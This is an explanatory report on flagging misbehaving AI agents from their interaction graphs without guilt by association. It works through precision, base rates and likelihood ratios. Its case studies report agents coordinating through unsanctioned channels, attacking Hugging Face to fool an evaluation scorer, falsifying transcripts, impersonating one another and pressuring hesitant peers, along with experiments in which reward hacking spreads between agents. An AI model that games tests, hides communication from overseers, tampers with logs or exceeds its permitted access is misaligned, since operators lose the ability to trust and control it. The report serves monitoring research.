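# Detecting misbehaving AI agents from their interaction graphs without guilt by association

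## What an interaction graph records and what a monitor infers from it

An AI agent is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task, memory and tools. Operators now run many agents together, and the agents send one another messages, work on the same files, hand over tasks and sometimes make payments. An interaction graph records these interactions. Each agent is a node, interactions are edges, and two agents joined by an edge are neighbours. A monitor is the person or program that watches the agents and decides which to flag as suspected of misbehaving.

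Once a monitor knows that one agent has misbehaved, it can use the graph to identify that agent's neighbours as further suspects. This is sometimes reasonable, because agents can copy one another, and interacting agents often share a task or a faulty tool. But an agent may also have a culprit for a neighbour because the culprit deceived it, because it refused the culprit's request, or because the operator put both on one project. Judging an agent guilty only because its neighbour misbehaved is guilt by association. The problem is to tell when a neighbour's misbehaviour is evidence against an agent, how strong that evidence is, and what the operator may do based on it.

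### Deployments and their logs

A multi-agent deployment can be small. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes the AI Village, in which the research initiative AI Digest gave a handful of agents (four at the start) a shared goal, memory files and a virtual computer each, and let them communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three stricter layouts: agents that take turns in a fixed cycle, a central orchestrator that hands out tasks, and an orchestrator with a shared ledger of plans and results. The layout does much to determine which agents are neighbours. Under an orchestrator, every worker is the orchestrator's neighbour, so if the orchestrator misbehaves, every worker has a misbehaving neighbour.

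Software wrapped around the agents writes the log. *Agent System Operations* (2026) shows a sample from a system that handles refunds. One line records the time to the millisecond, the name of the planning agent, a case number and the event "task decomposed". Another reports that the policy agent's output does not fit the expected format. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such records. Most logging tools keep the inputs and results of each operation, along with times, costs and the state of the workflow. Fewer keep the agent's reasoning or its permissions. This makes monitoring harder, because the same payment may be a violation for one agent and routine for another.

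Wang and colleagues also found that logs cover each agent's own activity better than interactions between agents. To record an interaction, a logging tool has to preserve who the two parties were and how their actions connect, which separate accounts from each end do not show. An interaction graph is therefore often a reconstruction. In the graph that He and colleagues use, tools as well as agents are nodes, and each edge carries a time and the content of the message or tool call. They keep the graph of permitted contacts separate from the graph of contacts that took place, and only the second records association.

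### Five agents, with and without the content

Suppose a company uses five agents to handle invoices. A hands out the work, B enters invoices in a shared spreadsheet, C checks the entries, D pays the invoices, and E receives payments for the supplier. B cannot find the purchase order for a $900 invoice and invents an order number so the entry will go through.

| Time | From | To | Kind | Content |
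|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A | B | message | "Enter invoice 118." |
| 09:04 | B | spreadsheet | file write | The invoice, with an invented order number |
| 09:06 | C | spreadsheet | file read | The same row |
| 09:07 | C | A | message | "This order number does not exist. Hold the invoice." |
| 09:09 | B | D | message | "Invoice 118 has passed its check." |
| 09:10 | D | E | payment | $900 |

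Only B misbehaved. A, C and D each have one tie to B (C's runs through the spreadsheet), and without the last column, nothing in the table distinguishes the agent that reported B from the agent that B deceived. The remaining columns would also fit a conspiracy in which C assures A that the invoice is in order and D pays it knowing that it is false. Both histories produce the same edges, so no method that uses only these edges can distinguish them.

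Analysts often simplify further. If they replace the spreadsheet with a direct edge between B and C, those two agents become neighbours just as B and D are, even though B and C never exchanged a message. If they also drop the times, a monitor cannot establish that C saw the false entry, because C might have opened the file before B wrote to it.

The edges of an interaction graph carry information even without the contents of the messages. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, studied what an outsider can learn from agents' encrypted traffic when only the sender, receiver, time, length and direction of each message are visible. On a corpus of real agent traffic, a classifier identified the kind of task at about six times the rate of chance. A query for a sanctions-screening agent followed by calls to payment and contract-review agents, for instance, suggests a cross-border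 deal. The classifier lost this advantage on workflows whose shape did not appear in its training data. Identifying the kind of task also doesn't show whether the agents are misbehaving, since an honest invoice and a fraudulent one can pass through the same agents in the same order.

An interaction graph's edges and the content of the interactions can point to different conclusions. In 2026, OpenAI agents spent roughly two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board (Fortune, 2026). *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours came from different agents more often than chance would predict. They did so less often: different agents made 88.55% of the pairs, a smaller share than under random relabelling, because agents tended to follow up their own edits. Yet 4,320 of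 the 13,692 edits (31.6%) used the vocabulary in which the agents relayed answers and status reports. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power with some 600 agents. An earlier version of the test found highly significant coordination, but it would have done so on any data because it excluded pairs made by a single agent before the comparison.

Bare edges may be most useful as an index. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, gave an auditing agent 100 records of office work, 44 of which contained a known failure. The auditor found all 44 with a fully annotated graph, with bare edges, and with no graph, since it could read the underlying messages in every condition. It finished 26% faster with bare edges than with no graph.

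### Why monitors look beyond the single agent

A monitor needs the interaction graph because some harms do not appear in any one agent's log. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used the company's model, Claude, to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and had passed these to other Claude agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson takes the case as evidence that a group of agents is often unsafe even when each member is safe.

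A group of agents can fail without any attacker. In one of the workflows that Ma and colleagues built, four customer-service agents each paid the same customer an amount within their own limits, but the payments totaled $54.99, over the $40 cap. No check at the point of payment counted what the other agents had already paid. A monitor has to examine the group to detect this failure, but detecting it doesn't identify a guilty agent, and it would be wrong to flag any of the four.

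The other reason is that agents have begun to coordinate where their operators did not expect it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) established in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. That same month, according to the *Incident Report* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent being tested for hacking ability left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and agents in other runs found and used them. No operator had set up these channels, so a graph of the official channels would have had no edges for these exchanges.

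Such contact is likely to become more common. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that interactions among agents will come to outnumber those that involve people. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) divides what a monitor can watch into outcomes, such as prices, bids and resource use, and communications, such as messages, tool calls and writes to memory. An interaction graph mostly records communications, whereas the overspent cap is an outcome.

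### Counting a monitor's mistakes

An agent misbehaves when it does something its operator has forbidden or would plainly forbid, such as inventing an order number or breaking into another company's servers. The definition concerns the agent's own acts. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 agents, and a full investigation later establishes what each one did.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
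| Misbehaved | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Did not misbehave | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all monitored agents that misbehave, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of misbehaving agents that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent agents that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged agents that did misbehave, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four flagged agents are therefore innocent, despite the high recall and low false-positive rate. Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 2 agents in 1,000 misbehaved and the other two rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 3%.

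Most monitors compute a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold can raise recall but also lets in more false positives. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate first and report the recall at that rate. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, do this for simulated committees of agents, some of which secretly collude over a vote. They mostly allow false alarms on 1% of the honest discussions, or 19 in 1,900. Because this rate is measured per discussion, it is a poor guide to how often any particular innocent member comes under suspicion. Readers have to check whether a published rate is per discussion or per member.

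### Three questions that a flag may answer

The table is for a monitor that checks whether each agent has misbehaved. A flag may instead mean that an agent was exposed, meaning that it saw or received something from a misbehaving agent, or that it is likely to misbehave next. The invoice agents show that one of these can be true of an agent without the others. C was exposed but did nothing wrong. D was also exposed and has broken no rule so far, but it may well pay another false invoice if B lies to it again. B misbehaved without being exposed, so a monitor that flagged only agents with misbehaving neighbours would have missed it.

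Mohsin and Rahman measured how badly a detector can confuse what an agent was told with what it did. They rebuilt a published detector that compares a model's internal activity with that of normal agents, and ran it on their committees. Some agents received a secret instruction to steer the vote. Others received the same instruction plus a note saying that they had decided to decline, and they did decline. The detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. It also flagged 76% of agents privately instructed to coordinate honestly, compared with 19% of agents given no special instruction.

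The detector is fairly good at telling whether an agent has received a private instruction, but as a test for collusion it wrongly flags 85% of the agents that were asked to collude and refused. An evaluation whose only innocent agents were uninstructed would have put the false-positive rate at 19% and hidden this problem. The detector at least had access to the model's internals. A monitor that sees only the graph's edges has less information, because an instruction leaves the same edge whether or not the recipient obeys it.

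An operator can check a forecast of an agent's behavior only by seeing what the agent does later. If the operator shuts the agent down before then, no one can tell whether the forecast was right.

### From contact to action

A monitor that goes from an edge in the graph to a measure against an agent relies on an inference with four steps:

1. The agent had contact with an agent that misbehaved.
2. Such contact makes misbehaviour more likely.
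3. It makes misbehaviour likely enough.
4. A high probability of misbehaviour is sufficient ground for acting against the agent.

The first step relies on the record, which can be wrong. The supposed culprit may be innocent, or the contact may have run through a channel that nobody logged. Names are also unreliable, since the agents on the German wiki posted under more than 3,700 of them, and an agent on an open wiki can use several. Agents may also tamper with the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale.

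The second step requires misbehaviour to be more common among agents with a guilty contact than among agents without one. Contact may cause misbehaviour (influence), or it may only correlate with it, for instance because similar agents tend to become linked (homophily). A correlation is enough to suspect an agent of something it has already done, but an operator who wants to prevent misbehaviour by cutting edges needs evidence of causation. Researchers do not always require causation. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) defines collusion by observed communication and harmful actions. It leaves out the requirement that the communication caused the actions, on the grounds that testing this would take simulations that a monitor cannot always run.

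The second step can hold while the third fails. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 agents had contact with a culprit, and that 8 of those 100 misbehaved, compared with 12 of the other 900. The agents with contact misbehaved at six times the rate of the others, 8% against 1.3%. Contact is therefore real evidence, but 92 of the 100 agents who had it are innocent, and what counts as "likely enough" must depend on what the operator means to do to them.

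More data can, at least in principle, settle the first three steps, but not the fourth, which concerns what an operator may do based on a probability. Suppose that 95 of every 100 agents with a certain kind of contact misbehaved, and that the monitor knows nothing else about them. The same 95% probability applies to all 100, so an operator who acts on it will treat the five that did not misbehave exactly like the other 95.

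## Contact, membership and participation: the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had detailed records of more than a thousand of the agents involved, so they could compare each agent's contacts with what it did. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days on site at OpenAI working through these records.

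An agent has contact with a group when something passes between it and a member, even if it only reads what the member wrote. It belongs to the group when it joins in the group's regular activities, for instance by posting under a name the others know, taking on work from them and following their rules. It participates in an act when it carries out part of it. The edges of an interaction graph show contact. A monitor also has to know what the exchanges were for to establish membership. It needs own-conduct evidence, meaning evidence of what the agent itself did, to establish participation.

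### How a request for help led to an attack

On 7 and 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of the others there. Late on 8 July an agent whose exercise was impossible used the store to ask for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had used it as a message board and posted 1,188 messages.

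The board's first users mostly traded hints about their exercises, and nobody founded it to attack Hugging Face. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the exercises, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject such answers. (OpenAI's scorer made no such check.) Groups of agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer, and one of these efforts led to Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. The attack began to grow rapidly early on 11 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at once, and the investigators could not establish why.

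| Agents | How the investigators identified them | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Launched on the exercises | OpenAI's account of its tests | Tens of thousands |
| On the message board | The board's address in the agent's record | About 1,200 |
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack | Reconstructed times of each agent's actions | 533 |
| In the attack | Actions in the agent's record | About 700 |

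The count of 1,200 members is generous, because a search for the board's address can also pick up agents that read the board but never posted. Some agents were much more involved. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that began with this coordinator.

### What being on the board showed

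About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the board (58%) took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor that flagged every agent on the board as an attacker would have been wrong about roughly 500 of them.

Being on the board was still strong evidence that an agent had taken part in the attack. Suppose that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the fewest that "tens of thousands" allows, and that all the attackers were on the board. Then 3.5% of all the agents took part, and an agent on the board was about 17 times as likely to have taken part as an agent picked at random. Flagging every agent on the board would have given a false-positive rate of only 2.6% (500 of the 19,300 agents that did not attack), but 42% of the flags would have been wrong.

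These data cannot show the recall of such a test, because the investigators found most of their records by searching for use of the board. They could have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

Whether a flag is wrong also depends on what the agent is accused of. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, so using the board was itself a breach, and a monitor that flagged all 1,200 for unauthorised communication would have made few mistakes. The 500 are innocent only of the attack, and some had spent days trying to cheat on the evaluation.

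Participation also varies widely. The count of 700 includes agents that only did preparatory work, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys, and some that joined briefly before moving on to something else. At the other end were eleven agents that an AI classifier identified as the main coordinators. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a borderline case in which one agent opened four files of results that attackers had already placed in a public dataset, but never entered Hugging Face's servers itself. An operator might reasonably treat that agent differently from a coordinator, even though both made use of the attack.

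An interaction graph could easily have hidden all these differences. If an analyst had replaced the board with direct edges between all its users, the 1,200 agents would have formed 719,400 pairs of neighbours. Wijk and colleagues counted 24,778 messages that one agent addressed to another, under a strict rule that probably misses many. Even if each message had connected a different pair, fewer than 4% of the pairs would have been connected. Every agent that stayed out of the attack would have had 700 attackers as neighbours and every attacker would have had 699, so the number of attackers among an agent's neighbours would have been useless for telling the two groups apart.

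### Why the share exceeds 90% among 533 agents

Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and were still active. More than 90% of them quickly joined in. All the agents belonged to the same board, so membership alone cannot explain the difference between 58% and 90%.

Timing explains much of it. The 1,200 include every agent that used the board between 8 and 13 July. Some had finished, run out of budget or crashed before 11 July, so they could not join the attack. Others arrived when it was already winding down. The 533 had the opportunity to join, and they knew the board well enough to hear of the attack at once.

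On the published figures, if at least 480 of the 533 took part, then at most 220 of the other 667 or so did, which is about a third. But that third is an average over very different agents. Some stopped before the attack and had almost no chance of joining, while others found the board on 11 July and joined the attack almost immediately. It would be a mistake to assign any of them a one-in-three probability without first checking when it was running.

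Being on the board also became stronger evidence of involvement during the day. When one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were already involved. The share then rose steeply, with another surge around noon, and passed 90%. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. The 700 agents joined gradually, as Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A monitor that estimated the share of attackers among board users in the early morning, and still used that estimate in the evening, would have greatly underestimated it.

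The agents that stayed on the board for hours were probably also unusually committed to its projects already. They had large budgets and hadn't given up on their exercises. Many had spent days on the problem of the scorer, which the attack seemed likely to solve.

The agents' reasoning supports this. Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it could assign each agent several motives. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' past attempts. Only 25 were acting on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents had their own reason to join and got the news and the means from the board.

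Other agents sometimes applied pressure as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

The 90% figure was found in hindsight, for agents selected using the start of the attack, which was not known beforehand. Before the attack, flagging the 533 agents would have been a forecast. Whether a forecast that accurate could justify acting against all of them is a separate question.

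### Agents that held back

Since more than 90% of the 533 agents joined, at most about 50 stayed out. Some of these may have been busy with other work. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided not to take part at all. It found files that another agent had uploaded to Hugging Face and inferred that the other agent was probably trying to run its own code there and reach hidden data. The investigators paraphrase its conclusion as "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it."

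This agent would look much like a recruit on an interaction graph. Its record is one of about 1,300 that the investigators reviewed, and they had nearly all of those records because the agents had been in contact with the board. This agent had also examined material from an attacker, which is how an agent that copied the attack would have started.

Other agents refused a single step but carried on with the rest. One had enough access to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It left them alone because it judged the ethical risk too great, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another agent vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, which it regarded as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a forum post presenting the investigation, pointed out that the same agent had found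 the Hugging Face credentials. A monitor that saw only the veto might have mistaken one of the most important attackers for a bystander.

In the example of the five invoice agents, C could clear itself by reporting B. A search of all the records from this attack found no agent that alerted a human to what others were doing, though between three and six considered it. OpenAI therefore could not have used reports to find the agents that disapproved.

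### How the investigators attributed conduct

Wijk and colleagues used the board to decide whose records to read, not to infer guilt. OpenAI searched the records of the evaluation for the board's address and found 1,196 that contained it, 1,074 from agents running an unreleased research model and 122 from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The records contained the agents' actions and reasoning and were often millions of tokens (word fragments) long.

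OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, picked because they contained signs of the attack itself, but most of the board messages tested could not be traced to an author in that collection. The investigators could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them.

With the larger collection, the investigators drew 100 messages at random, excluding shared files, and had an AI agent search for each message's author. It found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases. In six others it identified a likelyaauthor but not the action, usually because part of the record was missing. It found no author for the remaining message. The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

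Next, to classify what these agents had done, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every record and listed the entries in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly to help the attack. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5. This process produced the figure of about 700. Other AI agents then followed up on the results, and the investigators read selected passages themselves.

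The investigators also had to establish the order of events, since an agent could have learned of the attack from the board only if it read the board first. The records gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for single actions, so the investigators estimated the times of actions from moments when an agent saw a clock. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But estimates could be hours off when an agent rarely saw a clock.

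Attribution is much weaker without such records. In *Further public evidence of the OpenAI huggingface attack*, outside researchers worked from traces the attackers had left on public sites. The researchers say their conclusions about which agent did what, and why, are subjective and less well supported than their other findings.

### Limits of the attribution

The greatest weakness is the reliance on AI analysts. The investigators had little choice because there was so much material, but they found several errors in the analysts' work. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an act was malicious and deceptive. The same model had powered some of the attackers, and the investigators could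 not rule out that it lied to them.

The classifier returned ten hits for agents that had considered alerting a human, but only three to six were real, so its precision on that question was between 30% and 60%. The count of 700 agents that took part in the attack should be more reliable, because participation was far more common and probably easier to recognise, but Wijk and colleagues give no error rate for it. If the count were off by up to 50 in either direction, the share of board users that took part would be between 54% and 63%.

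Gaps in the records are more likely to make a guilty agent look innocent than the reverse. Most of the records are incomplete, and the investigators estimate that they have a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If a record is missing an agent's only contribution to the attack, the agent will look like a bystander. Some agents also communicated through other channels, and a search for this board's address would not find those messages.

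Agents chose their own handles, and nothing stopped one from posting under another's. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action by doing so. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, but only 19 had published a key by the end of that day. Similar handles could also mislead, because agents often named themselves after their exercise, and two with nearly the same handle could be separate agents working on the same problem. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. After tracing messages to records, they were fairly confident that a handle usually belonged to one agent, but a monitor with only the board's contents could not have checked this.

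Agents had also falsified small parts of some of these records, although OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

### Who reached the board

The agents on the board were not a random sample of those that OpenAI launched. Most had an exercise that they could not solve by the permitted route. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises cannot be solved that way. OpenAI instead counted the exercises that none of its models had ever solved, and found 198 of 898 (22%). These made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved exercise was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

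An agent with a solvable exercise could finish it and stop, but one with an impossible exercise kept looking for another way. This search led many of them to the shared software store and from there to the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to reach the board, because they had more time to explore.

About 90% of the members also ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. During training, some agents learned to leave one another messages in places not meant for messages, and OpenAI found that the training then reinforced the habit. Many members were therefore inclined to seek out other agents before they saw the board. Neither report gives the number of agents launched on each model, so the 90% figure may partly reflect OpenAI running this model more than others.

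Which model an agent ran seems to have mattered on the board as well. About 10% of the agents there ran GPT-5.6 Sol, but the investigators estimate that only about 5% of the agents in the attack did. If these rounded figures are right, a Sol agent on the board was roughly half as likely to take part in the attack as an agent running the research model.

Before any contact with the board, the typical member differed from the typical agent in its exercise, budget and model, each of which could have made it more likely to attack Hugging Face. The seventeenfold increase in probability combines the effects of these differences with any effect of the board itself. To separate them, OpenAI would at least have to compare agents that found the board with agents that did not, using the same model, exercise and budget. It often gave the same exercise to several agents, so it may have the data, but neither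 report makes the comparison.

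## How much a misbehaving neighbour tells about an agent

An agent on the message board was about 17 times as likely as a random agent to have attacked Hugging Face, yet 42% of the agents on the board took no part in the attack. Even strong evidence can leave considerable doubt when the base rate is low. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, and Bayes' rule combines it with the base rate to give a probability.

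### From a base rate to a probability

The likelihood ratio of a fact about an agent, such as that one of its neighbours cheated, is the share of guilty agents for which the fact holds divided by the share of innocent agents for which it holds. If a monitor flags every agent for which the fact holds, this ratio equals the monitor's recall divided by its false-positive rate. A ratio above 1 is evidence of guilt, a ratio below 1 is evidence of innocence, and a ratio of 1 means that the fact has no bearing on guilt.

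Bayes' rule works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. As the medical overview *Diagnostic tests performance indices* explains, the odds of a disease after a test result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For agents, this becomes:

odds of guilt, given the fact = odds of guilt from the base rate × likelihood ratio

The monitor in the first table of 1,000 agents had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so its flags have a likelihood ratio of 16. The base rate of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and a flag raises them to 16 to 49, which matches the table's precision of about 25%. At this base rate, a flagged agent is more likely guilty than innocent only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 49.

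For the Hugging Face attack, suppose again that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and that every attacker was on the board. The likelihood ratio is then 100% divided by 2.6%, or about 39. Multiplying the starting odds of 700 to 19,300 by this ratio gives odds of about 7 to 5, or a probability of 58%. The figure of 17 is a ratio of two probabilities, 58% and 3.5%, so using it as the likelihood ratio in the formula would give the wrong answer.

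Contact with a cheating agent can cause cheating, so exposing more agents can change both the base rate of cheating and the likelihood ratio for having a cheating neighbour. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, describes the ratio as unaffected by prevalence, which is reasonable for a blood test because the test doesn't cause the disease.

### One planted cheater among 256 agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how often agents cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments, preregistering the design, main outcome and predictions of each. They involved 20,111 agents from six commercial models, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of these ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

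The tasks were programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which alters the tests of ordinary problems to contradict the written specification. In one problem, the program has to count certain integers in a range, and the altered test changes the expected count for one range from 2 to 3. A correct program fails the altered test, so passing it is a sign of cheating. Vaid instructed agents not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed.

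To score the submissions, Vaid first used a program to flag suspicious code. Language models then read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest, without being told which condition the agent had been in. A flagged submission counted as a cheat if a model confirmed that it singled out visible test inputs, adjusted a value against the rules or modified the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest. Only 78% of the flags were correct in the first experiment, but after Vaid revised the program, at least 99% were correct in the next six.

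The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code, leaving 191 agents whose behaviour was under study. Every agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without being shown whether the tests had accepted it. Vaid varied whether an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, and whether the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

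Cheating spread on the first of the two problems Vaid used. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating reached 30% of agents within four rounds of the planted cheat. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated at a rate of 44%, compared with 2% for the other agents. In smaller experiments, Vaid randomly assigned agents to see a cheat or not, so there is little doubt that seeing a cheat can cause an agent to cheat.

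### A thousand agents at these rates

Suppose 1,000 agents cheat at the rates of 44% and 2%, and a monitor flags every agent with a cheating neighbour. The results depend on how many agents have such a neighbour.

| | Half of the agents exposed | 5% of the agents exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed agents, all flagged | 500 | 50 |
| Exposed agents that cheat | 220 | 22 |
| Exposed agents that are innocent | 280 | 28 |
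| Other agents that cheat | 10 | 19 |
| Base rate | 23% | 4.1% |
| Precision | 44% | 44% |
| Recall | 96% | 54% |
| False-positive rate | 36% | 2.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.6 | 18 |

When half of the agents are exposed, the monitor catches 220 of 230 cheats but also flags 280 innocent agents. When 5% are exposed, it flags only 28 innocent agents but misses almost half of the cheats. Precision stays at 44% because it is the share of exposed agents that cheat.

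The likelihood ratio rises from 2.6 to 18 as exposure becomes rarer, even though exposure has the same effect on any one agent. When exposure is common, many innocent agents are exposed too, so exposure does little to distinguish them from guilty ones. At these rates, the ratio would approach 1 if nearly every agent were exposed and about 38.5 if hardly any were.

A misbehaving neighbour can therefore be too little evidence to conclude that an agent is misbehaving, even where experiments have shown that influence is strong. In this example, exposure makes cheating 22 times as common, but most exposed agents still don't cheat.

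In a network where cheating has already spread widely, the absence of a cheating neighbour is much stronger evidence than the presence of one. When half of the agents have a cheating neighbour, learning that an agent has none lowers its probability of cheating from 23% to 2%, which divides the odds by about 15. Learning that it has one multiplies the odds by only 2.6.

A monitor that can read the agents' code doesn't need to judge any agent by its neighbours, because the kind of check that caught a neighbour would also work on the agent. The monitor can still use exposure to decide which agents to check first. When half of the agents are exposed, reading only those 500 agents' code would find 96% of the cheats with half the work.

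These figures are illustrative. Vaid's 44% and 2% pool different rounds and kinds of network, and both rates would probably change if the share of exposed agents changed, for instance because each exposed agent might have more or fewer cheating neighbours.

The pooled rates also include cheating that did not begin with the planted agent. Its six neighbours made up about 3% of the agents in question, but 11% of agents cheated in the first round after its cheat. Vaid found one possible reason in a separate experiment. After seeing the code of six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, while none did when the record was empty. An agent whose neighbours are all honest may therefore cheat because it has seen them fail, and a monitor that searches outward from known cheaters would miss it.

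### Models, labels and warnings

How much a cheating neighbour reveals about an agent depends on the agent's model. In one experiment, Vaid gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work and varied how many cheats it contained. The record marked each cheat as accepted.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
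| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A monitor that flagged every agent shown one accepted cheat would have been right for 96% of the luna agents and 58% of the terra agents. It would have been wrong for all 84 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in a companion experiment, because each one reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. With 84 trials, the true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 3.5%, so at least 96% of such flags on Claude agents would be wrong.

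Some agents cheated without any bad example. Vaid traced much of this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Zhong and colleagues found that wording had an even larger effect. On one set of problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and report any flawed test. A monitor that uses a base rate measured under one set of instructions could be badly wrong under another.

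Agents are also more likely to copy a neighbour's cheat if they see that it was accepted. When the record listed a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it, compared with 68% when an added line showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated. Vaid's explanation is that acceptance works as permission, while the code shows how to cheat. Agents can still learn the method from a rejected cheat. A search for duplicated code is unlikely to reveal this copying, because every cheating agent in the first experiment wrote its own version.

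An agent with one cheating neighbour can be likely or unlikely to cheat, depending on whether honest agents warn it. Vaid gave agents an unlabelled record of six teammates, exactly one of which had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated (76%). After one warning from an honest teammate, 12 did (15%), and after two warnings, 2 did (2.5%).

A warning had to come early and in the right place to work. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of warned agents cheated, compared with 20% of agents given the same warning about an unlabelled cheat. A note in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference, but a message in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas and goals that agents spread by persuasion, likewise reports that these did not spread to agents explicitly warned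 about such ideas.

### Other experiments and a different order of models

Claude Opus 5.5 alone is too little evidence to conclude that agents from one company resist bad examples and those from another do not. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse with earlier models. They trained small models on coding tasks until the models learned to trick the testing software, then showed the resulting work to agents running 14 other models. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak test and failed a stricter one.

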